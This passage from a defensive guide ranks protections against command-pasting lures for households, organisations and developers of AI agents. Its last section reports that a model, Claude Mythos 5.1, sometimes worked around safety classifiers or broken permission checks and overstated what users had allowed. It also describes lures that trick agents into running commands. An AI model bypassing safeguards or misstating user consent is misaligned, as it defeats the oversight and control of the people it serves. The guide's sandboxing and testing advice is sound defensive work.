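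Simulations for staff have the same weakness. Employees learn what their employer's test messages look like, and the first person to spot one may tell the whole office. An employer can reduce this by varying the messages and sending them to small groups at different times.

### An order for a household

A household can't run trials, so it should start with measures that work without anyone's attention. The first is to install system updates. On a Mac, macOS 26.4 or later includes the paste alert and the malware block, and on Windows, updates should bring Defender's new clipboard protection.

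The next defence is the rule that no genuine verification check requires anyone to run a command. It takes a minute to explain and also covers lures that no software recognises. Everyone should also know to disconnect the computer if they run such a command by mistake, and to change important passwords from a different computer.

Browser protection is third, using either Chrome's Enhanced Protection or Opera's Paste Protect. It comes after the rule because neither Google nor Opera has published a detection rate. A family that doesn't want to send data to Google can choose Opera's local check.

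Smart App Control on Windows is worth trying fourth, since the household can now turn it off if it blocks something useful and turn it back on later. Using standard accounts for daily work comes last, because it does little against information stealers.

A household that uses an AI agent should also restrict it to a browser, give it no terminal access, and keep it logged out of email and banking unless the task requires them. This takes priority over everything except the updates, because the agent may open pages while nobody is watching.

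### An order for an organisation

An organisation has more options, and the order should reflect how much work each one disrupts and how soon it helps.

1. **Check the records.** Produce a harmless version of a suspicious event on an ordinary employee's computer and confirm that an alert reaches an analyst. This takes days rather than months, and without it the organisation can't tell whether any later step works.
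2. **Close the routes that most staff never use.** Block the Run shortcut for people with no history of using it, then do the same for terminals and commands in File Explorer. Covering all three matters more than perfecting one, as the example with the uncovered route shows.
3. **Teach the rule and make reporting easy.** One button and a quick, friendly reply will probably do more than another annual course.
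4. **Turn on browser and clipboard protection centrally.** This covers staff who would never change the setting themselves. The organisation should first decide what copied text it is willing to send to a vendor.
5. **Remove administrator rights and restrict scripts.** These changes need testing against the company's own software, so they come after the ones that break almost nothing.
6. **Allow only approved programs for the people with the most dangerous access.** A full allowlist can take up to six months to build. Finance staff and those who manage the network are sensible places to start.

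The organisation can run a simulated lure after the first step to get a baseline, and another after each later step to see what changed. If it is introducing a measure in stages anyway, it takes almost no extra work to choose at random which departments get it first and compare them fairly with those still waiting.

Developers need a separate plan, since most of these steps exempt them. Keeping access keys for important systems off their everyday computers would reduce the harm from a malicious command, whether the developer or a coding agent ran it.

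### An order for an agent developer

Agent developers should give priority to measures that still work when the model is deceived. On Embrace the Red, Rehberger similarly recommends network boundaries, isolation, monitoring and endpoint detection, all outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also combines containment with blocking safeguards and monitoring. It follows a model from research to release, starting with the use of sandboxes to contain models during research.

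| Step | Why it comes here | What to test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the terminal unless the task needs it | A lure can't use an ability the agent lacks | Ask the agent to open one by every route it has, including the desktop |
| Isolate what remains, with no stored credentials and few permitted sites | It limits the harm from any command that does run | Run a harmless command and see which files and sites it can reach |
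| Put a confirmation gate outside the model | It covers tasks that do need a terminal | Count how many dangerous requests people approve, as well as how often the gate appears |
| Link every command to the page and the request behind it | An investigator will need this after a failure | Give an analyst a staged attack and see if they can find the lure page |
| Add detectors and choose or train a more resistant model | Both reduce the number of attacks that reach the other layers | Compare many lures, harmless tasks and an attacker who adapts |

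A coding agent can't do without a terminal, so its developer has to start with isolation and be stricter about it.

The tests should also check whether the agent tries to get around the controls when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish its task, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. OpenAI tests whether its models respect warnings and Auto-review. To test this with a lure, the developer could block the terminal halfway through a task and count how often the agent looks for another way to run the command.

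The developer should decide what counts as passing before seeing the results. A reasonable standard might be no executed commands in 300 runs of each lure, and a loss of no more than two in every 100 harmless tasks. The developer should repeat all the tests whenever the model, its settings or the surrounding software changes, and include some new lures not used in training.
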